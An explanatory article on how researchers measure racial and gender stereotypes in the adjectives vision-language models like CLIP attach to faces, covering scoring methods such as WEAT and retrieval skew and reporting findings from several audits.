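# Racial and gender stereotypes in the adjectives that vision-language models attach to people

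## What the models do and which words are at issue

A vision-language model is a computer system trained on images and text together. People use these models to search photo collections, sort pictures into categories and answer questions about them. The models also link words to people in pictures, and studies since 2021 have found that the words differ with the person's perceived race and gender. Some of these words describe looks, and others describe character or social rank. It is an open question whether the differences form one general pattern, in which some groups get the words about looks and others get the words about character and rank, or are separate stereotypes that occur in the same models.

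### Contrastive and generative models

A contrastive model scores how well an image and a piece of text match. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million images collected from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Two networks were trained together, one to turn an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other to turn a text into an embedding of the same length. Each round of training used 32,768 image-text pairs, which can be combined in just over a billion ways, only 32,768 of them genuine. The training made the embeddings of genuine pairs more similar and those of false pairs less similar. Nobody supplied labels for which faces looked honest or rich, so any link CLIP has between a face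 and the word "wealthy" comes from the images and texts that happened to appear together.

The match score is the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Given a photograph of a smiling woman and the captions "a photo of a beautiful person", "a photo of an honest person" and "a photo of a wealthy person", CLIP might return 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22. These figures are invented but realistic in size. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used the 2021 CLIP model to match favourable descriptions to three collections of face pictures and got average scores between about 0.22 and 0.24.

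Some captions match any portrait better than others do, so this woman's scores alone don't show that the model rates her as more beautiful than wealthy. For example, "a photo of an actor" matches a face better than "a photo of an apple" does, whoever the face belongs to. Comparing her scores with those of another photograph is more informative. If a man's picture scores 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24 on the same captions, then "beautiful" matches the woman better, "wealthy" matches the man better, and "honest" matches both equally. Researchers average such gaps over many faces to get an association score. The gaps can be tiny: in the artificial faces that Hausladen and colleagues used, the average match with favourable words was 0.236 for White faces, 0.232 for Black faces and 0.241 for Asian faces.

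A generative vision-language model takes a photograph and a written prompt and produces text. Given the prompt "Describe this person", it might write that a confident young woman is smiling at the camera. The model would have supplied the word "confident", since it isn't in the prompt. Most such models have three parts. In LLaVA-1.5, an open research model, these are a CLIP image network, a language model and a small two-layer network that connects them (*Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy*, 2026). The image network produces an embedding for each small patch of the picture, typically hundreds per image. The connecting network converts these embeddings into a form the language model can process alongside the prompt, and the language model then writes its answer piece by piece.

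CLIP's design therefore matters for many other models. According to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), generative models most often use image networks with CLIP-style training. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) lists Kimi-2.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL among the open models that build on SigLIP, a 2023 revision of CLIP from Google DeepMind with a different training formula. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the image network determines what visual information reaches the language model. But the language model also adds associations from its training text. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) tested four early generative models. They assumed that the image network,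 the language model and the joint training all contribute to a biased answer, and left separating their effects to later work.

The two designs also yield different evidence. A contrastive model scores every word it is given, including words no user would type, whereas a generative model outputs only a few of the words it could have produced and can return a refusal instead.

### Appearance, character and status

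Appearance words describe looks, character words describe traits and abilities, and status words describe social or economic rank. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compiled 374 words for auditing models. They drew on earlier word lists and on suggestions from the language model GPT-3.5, keeping about 40% of the suggestions. They acknowledge that their choices lean towards Western concerns. The examples in this table all come from their lists.

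| Class | Praise | Blame or low regard |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | beautiful, handsome, elegant | ugly, unattractive, disfigured |
| Character | brave, loyal, intelligent | lazy, bossy, untrustworthy |
| Status | wealthy, elite, educated | poor, homeless, illiterate |

The boundaries between the three classes are not sharp. Hamidieh and colleagues put "smart" and "dumb" under education and wealth, but both words describe an ability and so count as character words here. They list "lazy" twice, once under behaviour and once under education and wealth, alongside "poor" and "low-wage". Some appearance words, such as "tall", are neither positive nor negative. "Exotic" and "foreign" fit none of the three classes. They are signs of exoticisation, which means presenting a group as alluring or strange compared with an unstated norm.

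Each class contains both positive and negative words, so a word's class doesn't determine its valence (how positive or negative it is). An auditor who measured only valence would find no difference between a group that models call beautiful and a group that models call honest. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) similarly criticizes commonly used sentiment scores and supplements them with scores for warmth and competence.

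### What psychologists know about the content of stereotypes

Warmth and competence come from the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues set out in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002). Warmth concerns a group's intentions towards others, and competence its ability to carry them out. Nine samples of people rated groups defined by gender, ethnicity, race, class, age or disability, and many of the resulting stereotypes were mixed, high on one dimension and low on the other. In the paper's examples, people like housewives because they see them as sweet and harmless, and dislike rich people because they see them as cold. People pity groups they see as warm but low in competence, and envy groups they see as competent but low in warmth. Raters also expected high-status groups to be competent and groups that compete with their own to be cold.

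In *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) objected that earlier researchers had fixed these two dimensions in advance. In seven studies with 4,451 participants, they looked for the dimensions people use unprompted. The main one was agency, which in this model includes socioeconomic success, followed by beliefs, from conservative to progressive. Communion, the counterpart of warmth, emerged from where a group stood on agency and beliefs rather than as a separate dimension.

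The two models differ in whether they separate rank from character, which matters for comparing both with looks. The stereotype content model separates them because it treats status as something that makes a group seem competent. The later model combines them, and when Hausladen and colleagues turned it into captions for CLIP, their words for positive agency included "wealthy" and "high-status" along with "confident" and "competitive". A gap in "agency" could therefore come from character words, status words or both, and only scores for the individual words can show which.

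*Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, names six dimensions in common use: morality, friendliness, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs. None of them covers appearance. An audit that takes its vocabulary only from these dimensions can find differences in character and status, but it cannot detect whether words about looks are applied more to one group than another.

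### Why flattery can harm

A positive stereotype is a favourable belief about a whole group, such as the belief that women are caring. Czopp, Kay and Cheryan (2015), in *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful*, argue that such beliefs persist partly because they are complimentary, and that they serve to justify existing inequality between groups. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) cite evidence that positive stereotypes can worsen people's performance in the field where they are supposed to excel, steer them into certain careers and subject them to unfairly high expectations.

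Positive stereotypes can also encourage negative ones. In an experiment by Kay and colleagues, which Medical Xpress (2013) reported, participants judged how likely people with various names were to do kind or criminal things. Those with more exposure to a positive stereotype about Black people were more likely to link stereotypically Black names with cheating and crime. Positive stereotypes may also harm people outside the group they describe. *Presumed Competent*, a review of research on Asian Americans in schools and work, describes a finding that teachers over-rate Asian students relative to White students with comparable test scores, and that the presence of a single Asian student in a classroom makes teachers' assessments of Black and Hispanic students more negative. The review also reports a benefit for some students, who perform better when others expect them to do well.

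Repeating a positive stereotype makes people slightly more accepting of it. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) showed American participants 20 positive stereotypes for two seconds each, then asked about these and 20 others. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the repeated statements as truer (65.6 against 63.2), and a separate group rated applying them to a new person as less wrong (42.1 against 44.2). These small shifts followed a single earlier reading. A model that repeatedly attaches the same compliment to the same group would supply many more, but none of these experiments used a vision-language model's output, so applying their results to such models is an inference.

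### Three standards for "unbiased"

Whether a difference counts as bias depends on how an unbiased model is expected to behave. Most audits of contrastive models expect it to associate a word equally with each group. Hamidieh and colleagues rank the pictures in FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race and gender, by how well they match a caption, and keep the top 100. If the word is free of bias, each of the seven racial groups should supply about 14 of them. Hausladen and colleagues likewise judge bias against what they call a "statistically neutral standard". By that standard, a model that links "CEO" more strongly with men is biased, even though men run more large American firms than women do.

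Someone who thinks such a model is merely accurate instead compares its associations with the proportions among actual people, and calls the model biased only where the two differ.

Fraser and Kiritchenko hold that if a picture does not settle a question, a model should say so, or at least answer at random. If the picture contains a relevant cue, such as a business suit, the model may use it, but its answers should be the same whatever the person's gender or skin colour. In one of their test scenes, a person is wearing hospital scrubs, and the model is asked whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. Suppose that in some hospital 80% of the women in scrubs and 50% of the men in scrubs are nurses, and the rest are doctors.

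| The model's answers | Equal association | Real-world frequencies | Declining when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" for every woman, "doctor" for every man | biased | biased, exaggerates the gap | should not have answered |
| "Nurse" for 80% of women and 50% of men | biased | unbiased | should not have answered |
| "Nurse" for 65% of each | unbiased | biased, erases the gap | should not have answered |
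| "The picture does not settle it", for everyone | unbiased | nothing to compare | correct |

As long as the real proportions differ, no model that answers can satisfy both equal association and real-world frequencies. The frequency standard is also weak because it applies to groups, while the question is about one person. The model in the table's second row is right about the hospital as a whole but will still call some of its women doctors nurses, a mistake that women in medicine already encounter from colleagues and patients.

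These standards apply differently to the three word classes. Surveys can show who is wealthy, but there is no comparable record of who is honest, so real-world frequencies cannot justify a gap in most character words. A portrait cannot show honesty either, so declining is the obvious answer to a question about it. A photograph does show whether someone is tall or elegantly dressed, and a model that refused to mention appearance would be of little use. A gap in appearance words is therefore harder to call an error than an equally large gap in character words. Contrastive models cannot decline, because they return a cosine similarity between the image and any caption.

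Equal treatment also becomes less attractive when a model writes at length. Fraser and Kiritchenko ask whether anyone wants stories so uniform that a reader could not tell which of four people a story was about. They note that critics of racial colour-blindness see it as a way of denying discrimination, and that a story about a Black character might reasonably mention obstacles that a story about a white character would not. But they doubt that an invented story of hardship about an invented person does much good, and it may well spread the stereotype further. They say the right approach depends on the application.

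### Perceived race and gender

All these comparisons require sorting the pictures into groups by appearance. For FairFace, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk assigned each face one of two genders and one of seven racial groups. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are themselves a product of human stereotyping, and that people may identify with a different race or gender over time. Fraser and Kiritchenko had an image generator draw a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in each scene. They state that no one can reliably identify race or gender from appearance alone, and that their pictures rely on a narrow range of stereotypical cues.

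For some purposes this is the right thing to measure. Like a human viewer, the model has only the image, so a study of perceived race can show how the model responds to faces that most viewers would call Black. It cannot show how the model treats people who identify as Black but whom viewers would place in another group, and if it uses only two gender labels, it cannot show how the model treats nonbinary people.

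Studies also use different racial categories. FairFace separates East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces, whereas the artificial faces that Hausladen and colleagues used are grouped only as Asian, Black or White. A result for "Asian women" from the artificial faces may therefore not hold for East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian women in FairFace.

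## How the association between a face and an adjective is scored

To test whether a model links "beautiful" or "honest" more strongly with one group than with another, researchers take many photographs of faces that annotators have sorted by perceived race and gender, insert each adjective into a caption, and compute the cosine similarity between every face and every caption. They then compare the groups, either by averaging over all the faces or by looking only at the faces that match a caption best, and check whether chance could explain the gap. Small choices in this procedure can change the size of the measured gap and sometimes its direction.

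### Faces, words and captions

Two common sources of faces are FairFace, with 108,501 images, and UTKFace, with about 20,000. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) used both in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* and noted that they differ in lighting, colour quality and camera angle. UTKFace also puts Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people in a single category called "Others", so these groups can't be studied separately. Everyday photographs are harder to use. *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (2020), an early study of models that combine images and text, could run only some of its tests on two large sets of captioned pictures because those sets lacked the gender and racial diversity needed for a balanced comparison.

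The choice of words also affects the score. Berg and colleagues used pairs of adjectives such as "smart" and "dumb" or "attractive" and "unattractive". They left out "happy" and "sad", which depend on facial expression, and "beautiful" and "handsome", which English speakers apply unequally to women and men. These exclusions are sensible for a general measure of bias, but they remove some of the most interesting candidates for a study of appearance words. Word lists can also include gendered words by accident. The list of positive words in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) includes "brotherhood" and "sweetie". If men and women scored differently on such a list, those two words might partly explain the difference.

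CLIP learned from captions rather than single words, so researchers put each word into a caption. Hamidieh and colleagues used "a photo of a/an [adjective] person" for adjectives and wrote similar captions for occupations and activities, such as "a photo of a homemaker". Hausladen and colleagues used four templates for each adjective, including "This is a [adjective] person" and "Cropped face photo of a [adjective] person", and averaged the four similarities so that the result would not depend on a single wording.

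### Scoring one word at a time

Hamidieh and colleagues score each caption against each group with a measure they call C-ASC. For a caption *c* and a group of faces *G*, with all the other faces in the collection written as *Ḡ* and the whole collection as *D*, it is

$$\text{C-ASC}(c,G)=\frac{\text{mean}_{g\in G}\cos(c,g)-\text{mean}_{g'\in \bar G}\cos(c,g')}{\text{std}_{u\in D}\cos(c,u)}$$

The score is the difference between the group's average match with the caption and everyone else's, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the matches vary across all the faces. In an invented example, the faces of East Asian women match "a photo of a smart person" with an average of 0.232, all other faces average 0.226, and the standard deviation is 0.012. The score is (0.232 − 0.226) / 0.012 = 0.5, so the group's average is half a standard deviation above that of the other faces.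 If the matches follow bell curves of about equal width, a randomly chosen face from the group will match the caption more closely than a randomly chosen face from outside it about 64% of the time.

The same data can give a gap of 0.006 and a score of 0.5, because CLIP's similarities for portraits fall in a narrow band and the score divides the gap by their spread. In the artificial faces that Hausladen and colleagues used, Asian and Black faces differed by less than 0.01 in their average match with favourable words, but the effect size between the two groups, averaged over all the dimensions of social perception, was 0.68.

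The more informative figure depends on how the model is used. An image search ranks faces against one another for a single caption, so a gap that is large relative to the spread of scores will reorder the results even if it is tiny in absolute terms. A program that picks the best of several captions for one face compares captions, so a shift of 0.006 changes the outcome only when two captions' scores were already that close.

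The score also depends on the set of photographs. Hausladen and colleagues compared photographs of men and women from different collections, using the same CLIP model and the same words. The effect size was −0.36 in UTKFace but only −0.08 in FairFace, which is almost no gender difference. A negative number means that the women's photographs matched the words better.

### Subtracting a neutral caption

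Some faces match every caption about people better than others do. When Hausladen and colleagues gave CLIP the caption "a photo of a person", with no adjective at all, Asian women's faces matched it significantly better than those of any other group, and Black men's faces significantly worse. A group with a head start of this kind will seem more honest, more intelligent and more wealthy, and also more dishonest and more poor. To remove it, they subtracted each face's match with the neutral caption from its match with the caption containing the adjective:

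$$\Delta\cos(\text{face},\text{adjective})=\cos(\text{face},\text{“a photo of a [adjective] person”})-\cos(\text{face},\text{“a photo of a person”})$$

They averaged this difference over their templates. An example with two invented faces shows how much the subtraction can matter.

| | "a photo of a person" | "a photo of a smart person" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 0.245 | 0.243 | −0.002 |
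| Face 2 | 0.230 | 0.233 | +0.003 |

The raw similarity to the caption with "smart" is 0.010 higher for the first face than for the second. But adding "smart" slightly lowered the caption's similarity to the first face and raised its similarity to the second. Subtracting each face's similarity to the caption without "smart" gives the second face a score 0.005 higher than the first.

The correction also removes differences unrelated to race or gender. Hausladen and colleagues found that background, hairstyle and face shape appear to affect how well a picture matches the neutral caption. They also found that the corrected scores varied less from face to face than the raw ones.

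Subtracting the neutral caption's score can hide a bias. If CLIP matches Black men's faces less well with the word "person", that is itself an association, and arguably a worse one than a gap in "smart", so a careful audit would report the neutral scores as well. The corrected scores can also still depend on camera angle. When a face in the artificial pictures turned to the side, its raw similarities fell, while the differences from the neutral caption moved closer to zero for favourable and unfavourable words alike. A collection with more profile shots of one group than of another could therefore show a gap in the corrected scores from camera angle alone.

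### Contrasting two lists of words

C-ASC is a simplified form of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In that experiment, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. They are quicker when flowers and pleasant words share one response and insects and unpleasant words share another than when the pairing is reversed. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely the ideas are linked.

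*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings from GloVe, a model that bases each word's embedding on the words that occur near it in web text. Flower names were closer than insect names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the human experiment. European American first names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41, compared with 1.17 in humans. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the human and machine figures directly, because psychologists measure variation among people and an embedding model has no participants.

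The test needs two sets of targets, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attributes, *A* and *B*. Each target *w* first gets a score for how much closer it lies to *A* than to *B*:

$$s(w,A,B)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the gap between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation over all the targets:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

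If the two target sets are equally large, *d* can't go above 2 or below −2.

The formulas also work without words. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, used pictures for all four sets and called the result the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT). They applied it to two image models trained without captions or labels. The pictures stand for ideas such as "career" or "pleasant", and Steed and Caliskan note that this works only if the pictures represent the intended idea and not another category that looks similar. *I-CARE* (2026) applies the test to pictures from image generators to see whether making a generator unlearn something also changes its other associations.

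The cross-modal version, which mixes pictures and text, suits questions about faces and adjectives. Berg and colleagues used words as the targets and faces as the attributes, but the roles can be swapped. The numerator of the effect size stays the same, since both arrangements add and subtract the same four averages. The denominator changes because it measures how much the targets vary, and these may be words or faces. Two researchers could therefore correctly publish different effect sizes for the same model, faces and words.

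Suppose we want to test whether a model describes one group by looks and another by character. The targets are the faces of the two groups, and the attributes are a list of appearance words and a list of character words. In this invented example, the faces in group 1 match the appearance words better than the character words by 0.010 on average. For group 2 the difference is 0.004, and the standard deviation over all the faces is 0.008. The effect size is (0.010 − 0.004) / 0.008 = 0.75, close to what psychologists would call large. Several quite different situations produce exactly this number, so it does not by itself show that the model associates group 1 with looks.

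| Invented average match | Appearance words | Character words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | 0.234 | 0.230 | 0.004 |
| Group 1, if appearance is higher | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.010 |
| Group 1, if character is lower | 0.234 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| Group 1, if both are higher | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.010 |

In the second row, group 1 matches appearance words better than group 2 does, and the two groups match character words equally well. In the third row, the groups match appearance words equally well, but group 1 matches character words less well. In the last row, group 1 matches character words better than group 2 does. A WEAT contrast between appearance and character can't distinguish these cases, so by itself it can't show that models associate some groups with appearance words in place of character words.

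The contrast has an advantage over C-ASC because it subtracts one caption's match from another's for the same face, which cancels any general tendency of that face to match captions about people without needing a neutral caption. A one-word score shows which word's match changed but includes that tendency. Computing one-word scores after subtracting the neutral caption's match removes the tendency and still shows which word changed, and it is the best of these options for the question of appearance against character.

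A high score for "honest" doesn't mean that "dishonest" scores low. Hausladen and colleagues found that in CLIP's text embeddings, adjectives with opposite meanings lie about as close together as adjectives with similar meanings. They therefore chose a one-word version of WEAT, because the original treats its two lists of adjectives as opposites. A group that scores high on a compliment may also score high on the matching insult, so both are worth checking.

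### How WEAT can overstate a bias

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias in some word embeddings. In one of their arguments, each target set contains a single word, with scores *s₁* and *s₂*. The effect size is *s₁* − *s₂* divided by the standard deviation of the two scores, which is half the distance between them, so it is always 2 or −2, however close the scores are. When they compared "dog" with "cat", using "womanly" and "manly" as the attributes, the scores differed by 0.001, but the effect size was 2.0, the maximum.

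A researcher can get almost any answer by choosing which attribute words to use. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman".

Their other argument concerns word frequency. In GloVe and similar models, the length of a word's embedding depends on how often the word occurs, and cosine similarity divides by that length. A word with equally strong links to "male" and "female" can therefore have unequal cosines with them if one of the two is more common in the training text. This proof depends on how those models are built and doesn't apply to CLIP, which is trained with cosines from the start. The arithmetic about single words, however, holds for any embedding. Real audits reduce the problem by using more than one word or face per set, but a list of five or six near-synonyms that barely vary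 can still turn a trivial gap into a large effect.

Berg and colleagues ran the cross-modal WEAT for gender on several versions of CLIP and concluded that it was unsuitable for vision-language models. Small changes to the wording of the template turned the result from positive to negative, and UTKFace and FairFace gave results with opposite signs. They suggest that a test designed for single words works poorly on whole sentences. The gender gap may also have been close to zero, in which case any small disturbance could change its sign. Either explanation is a reason to distrust a WEAT result from a single template and a single set of faces.

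An untrained network is a useful check because it can't have learned a stereotype. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) applied the iEAT to an object detector with random starting values and still found statistically significant biases in some categories. The paper concludes that the results for combinations of race and gender were probably false positives.

### Testing against chance

Even if a model made no distinction between two groups, their average scores would differ slightly, because no two sets of photographs are the same. The usual check is a permutation test. Researchers pool the targets from both groups, deal them out again at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recompute the gap. They repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random deals that produce a larger gap than the real grouping did:

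$$p=\Pr\big[T(X_i,Y_i)>T(X,Y)\big]$$

Here *T* is the sum of the scores *s* over the first set of targets minus the sum over the second, and *Xᵢ* and *Yᵢ* are the two sets of faces from one random split. If 1 in 100 random splits gives a higher score than the real grouping, then *p* is 0.01. With four faces in each group there are 70 possible splits, and a computer can try them all. With 100 in each there are more than 10⁵⁸, so in practice it tries a random sample.

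The test is one-sided, so a reader who looks only for p-values below 0.05 will miss significant associations in the opposite direction. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which adapts the formula to groups of unequal size, explains that a negative effect size with a p-value above 0.95 means such an association.

Very small sets give meaningless p-values. In the comparison of "door" and "curtain" there are only two possible deals, the real one and its reverse. When the real one has the larger gap, the formula gives *p* = 0, even though two deals are too few to provide any evidence. In very large sets, even a tiny effect can look highly significant. With 10,000 faces in each group, an effect size of just 0.05 would give a p-value of about 0.0002, so the p-value can't replace the effect size. The effect size can't replace the p-value either, since a large effect size doesn't guarantee strong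 significance, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes.

WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists in a model, but a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that none does, according to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024). Steed and Caliskan tried to reproduce 15 biases that earlier studies had documented, and succeeded with 8. The other 7 tests all came from experiments with only a few pictures, so some of them probably failed for lack of data.

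The conclusion a test supports also depends on which items the researchers shuffle. If they shuffle faces, a low p-value suggests that the gap would reappear with other faces from the same source, but the test treats the word list as fixed. To make a claim about appearance words in general, rather than the 20 on a particular list, they would also have to test whether the gap holds across words. Testing more words increases the expected number of false positives. Scoring 374 words against seven racial groups makes 2,618 comparisons, of which about 131 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance in a model with no associations.

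### Counting the best matches

Averages over thousands of faces are some distance from what a person searching for "a photo of an intelligent person" sees, which is a page of the best matches. The top-100 lists that Hamidieh and colleagues draw from FairFace come closer to that. The researchers summarise each list as normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the pictures are spread over *n* groups with shares *p₁* to *pₙ*:

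$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j\ln p_j$$

*H* is 1 if every group has the same share and 0 if all the pictures come from one group. Suppose that 40 of the 100 faces are Middle Eastern and each of the other six groups supplies 10. The sum is 0.4 × 0.916 + 6 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.748, and dividing by ln 7 = 1.946 gives about 0.90. The score is this close to 1 even though one group has nearly three times its equal share, because the scale is compressed at the top. A score of 1 is also a slightly too high benchmark, since 100 faces drawn at random from seven equal groups would score about 0.98 on average.

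Entropy also doesn't show which groups appear more or less often in the results. If the 40 faces had been White, the score would still be 0.90. If one group were missing and the other six shared the results almost equally, the score would be about 0.92, slightly better than before. Hamidieh and colleagues average the entropies of all the words in a category to compare, for instance, appearance with occupation. A low average for appearance would show that models apply such words unequally, but not whether the same group gets most of them, because "handsome" might retrieve men and "pretty" women, and both would lower the average.

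Skew keeps the direction. For each group it is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the desired share:

$$\text{Skew}_j=\ln\frac{\text{actual share of group } j}{\text{desired share of group } j}$$

In the invented case, the desired share is one seventh. The group with 40 faces has a skew of ln(0.40 / 0.143) = 1.03, and each of the others has ln(0.10 / 0.143) = −0.36. Berg and colleagues report the largest value over all the groups, called MaxSkew, which measures the biggest unfair advantage. MaxSkew does not measure exclusion, so it is only about 0.17 in the case where one group does not appear at all.

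Skew depends on how many pictures one retrieves, so Berg and colleagues also use a measure that covers the whole ranking, known as NDKL. At each position *i* it compares the mix of groups among the top *i* pictures, *Dᵢ*, with the desired mix, *D\**, and then averages the comparisons with more weight on the early positions:

$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\,D_{\text{KL}}(D_i\,\|\,D^*),\qquad Z=\sum_i\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

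*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The top-ranked picture counts about ten times as much as the thousandth. Like entropy, NDKL does not indicate which group is favoured, so a search that favours men gets the same score as one that favours women equally strongly.

Berg and colleagues prefer MaxSkew and NDKL to WEAT because the two were more consistent across templates, models and collections. Neither can be negative, and so neither can change sign, which explains part of that consistency. Their figures still vary a good deal. For one CLIP model, MaxSkew for gender in the top 1,000 pictures was 0.233 in FairFace and 0.034 in UTKFace, which corresponds to the favoured gender making up about 63% of those pictures in FairFace and 52% in UTKFace.

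Retrieval scores and average scores can also differ for the same word. In another invented example, two groups of equal size have the same average match, 0.226, but standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.014. The gap between their averages is zero, but if the results include only faces above 0.262, the more varied group will supply nearly four times as many of them. A search engine's users would see a strong bias that the averages don't show, so an audit that reports only one kind of score is incomplete.

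### When the image and text networks disagree

A cosine similarity between a face and a caption depends on both of CLIP's networks, and the two haven't learned the same associations. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, tested each network separately, using the iEAT for pictures and a sentence version of WEAT for text. They found a significant link between men and careers in the image network, and significant biases involving race and involving gender and science in the text network. The science effect was large but ran against the usual stereotype, linking women with science and men with the liberal arts. The same test on the image network gave a small effect in the stereotypical direction that wasn't significant.

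Testing one of CLIP's networks is therefore an unreliable way to predict results for the other, and neither test measures which adjectives the model attaches to a face. Measuring that requires comparing faces with adjectives directly. The separate tests can then help trace where an association came from and help remove it. Zhang and colleagues argue that correcting only one network misaligns the two and makes the model worse at matching pictures with text.

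These scores are a less certain guide to bias in a finished product. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that WEAT scores for word embeddings did not correlate with bias in the systems built on them. The scores apply much more directly to image search than to a generative model such as LLaVA, because the search engine ranks pictures by the same similarities that researchers measure, while LLaVA's language model can add or suppress an adjective.

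## Audits of photographs: which words CLIP models attach to which groups

Researchers began testing CLIP on photographs of people in 2021, the year of its release, using short lists of insults, occupations and words about nationality. In 2024 Hamidieh and colleagues published an audit that used 374 words. They found strong stereotypes about several groups, but the groups didn't divide cleanly into those that got words about looks and those that got words about character or rank.

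### The first audits

In *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI audited its own model by recording which of 21 labels CLIP matched best with each of 10,000 FairFace photographs. Fourteen labels named a race and a gender, three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person") and four were "animal" and the names of three apes. CLIP gave one of the animal labels to 14.4% of Black faces and to no more than 7.6% of any other group. It gave the crime labels most often to White faces (24.9%) and Indian faces (24.4%), less often to Black faces (16.4%) and rarely to East Asian faces (1.3%).

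These rates depend on which labels are available. When the researchers added the label "child", the share of 10-to-19-year-olds given a crime or animal label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%.

They also tested photographs of members of the US Congress, using labels that three commercial image-recognition services had produced for the same pictures. CLIP attached words about hair and looks, such as "blonde", more often to women, and high-status jobs, such as "executive" and "doctor", more often to men, although everyone pictured sat in Congress. This gender difference is close to a split between appearance and status, but it depended on the minimum score a label needed. When the researchers lowered that minimum from 4% to 0.5%, the labels typical of men shifted to clothing, such as "suit" and "tie". *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises another audit, which found that CLIP linked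 "knowledgeable" with men and "feminine" with women, and that the jobs it linked with men had higher median salaries.

Other early work tested which people CLIP matches with the plain word "person". Linguists call the ordinary form of a word unmarked ("lion") and the special form marked ("lioness"). Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, applied this distinction to FairFace photos by comparing the caption "a photo of a person" with captions that name a race. The plain caption was the best match for 47.9% of White faces, under 17% of Middle Eastern faces and 5% or less of every other group. When the other captions named a gender instead, the plain caption was the best match for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Hausladen and colleagues later ran a simpler comparison on three collections, and the plain caption matched better than the one with "white" for 33% to 54%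 of White faces.

Markedness may explain why OpenAI's test gave White faces the most crime labels. If CLIP gives "White man" a low score for a White man's face, another label on the list can more easily score higher. This is only a plausible guess, because the two studies used CLIP models of different sizes.

*American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) found that CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP, also associated being American with being White. The study used standardised photographs of people who had stated their own race. In all three models, White faces were closer than Asian faces to words such as "we" and "our", as opposed to "they" and "other", with effect sizes above 0.4. White faces were also closer to patriotism and to being born in America, but further from treating people of all backgrounds equally. When asked whether the person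 in the photograph was American, BLIP answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) found that CLIP tended to label multiracial people as members of the minority group.

A model can mark a group as foreign by matching its members less well with "American" or "person", and an audit that scores only flattering or insulting adjectives will miss this.

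### The 374-word audit

Hamidieh and colleagues' word list, So-B-IT, covers appearance, behaviour, education and wealth, crime, health, media stereotypes, politics, religion and occupation. They tested four models: OpenAI's original CLIP; OpenCLIP, an open version trained on two billion web images and their captions; FaceCLIP, trained on web pictures of faces; and DebiasCLIP, which Berg and colleagues had altered to reduce gender bias. They scored each word by how evenly the 100 FairFace portraits that a model ranked highest for it were spread across the groups.

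Averaged over the words in each category, associations differed by gender far more for occupations than for any other category. Differences by race were largest for religion, politics, and education and wealth. Words about looks did not show the largest differences by either gender or race. Among the four models, OpenCLIP's associations varied least by race and most by gender, while DebiasCLIP's varied most by race.

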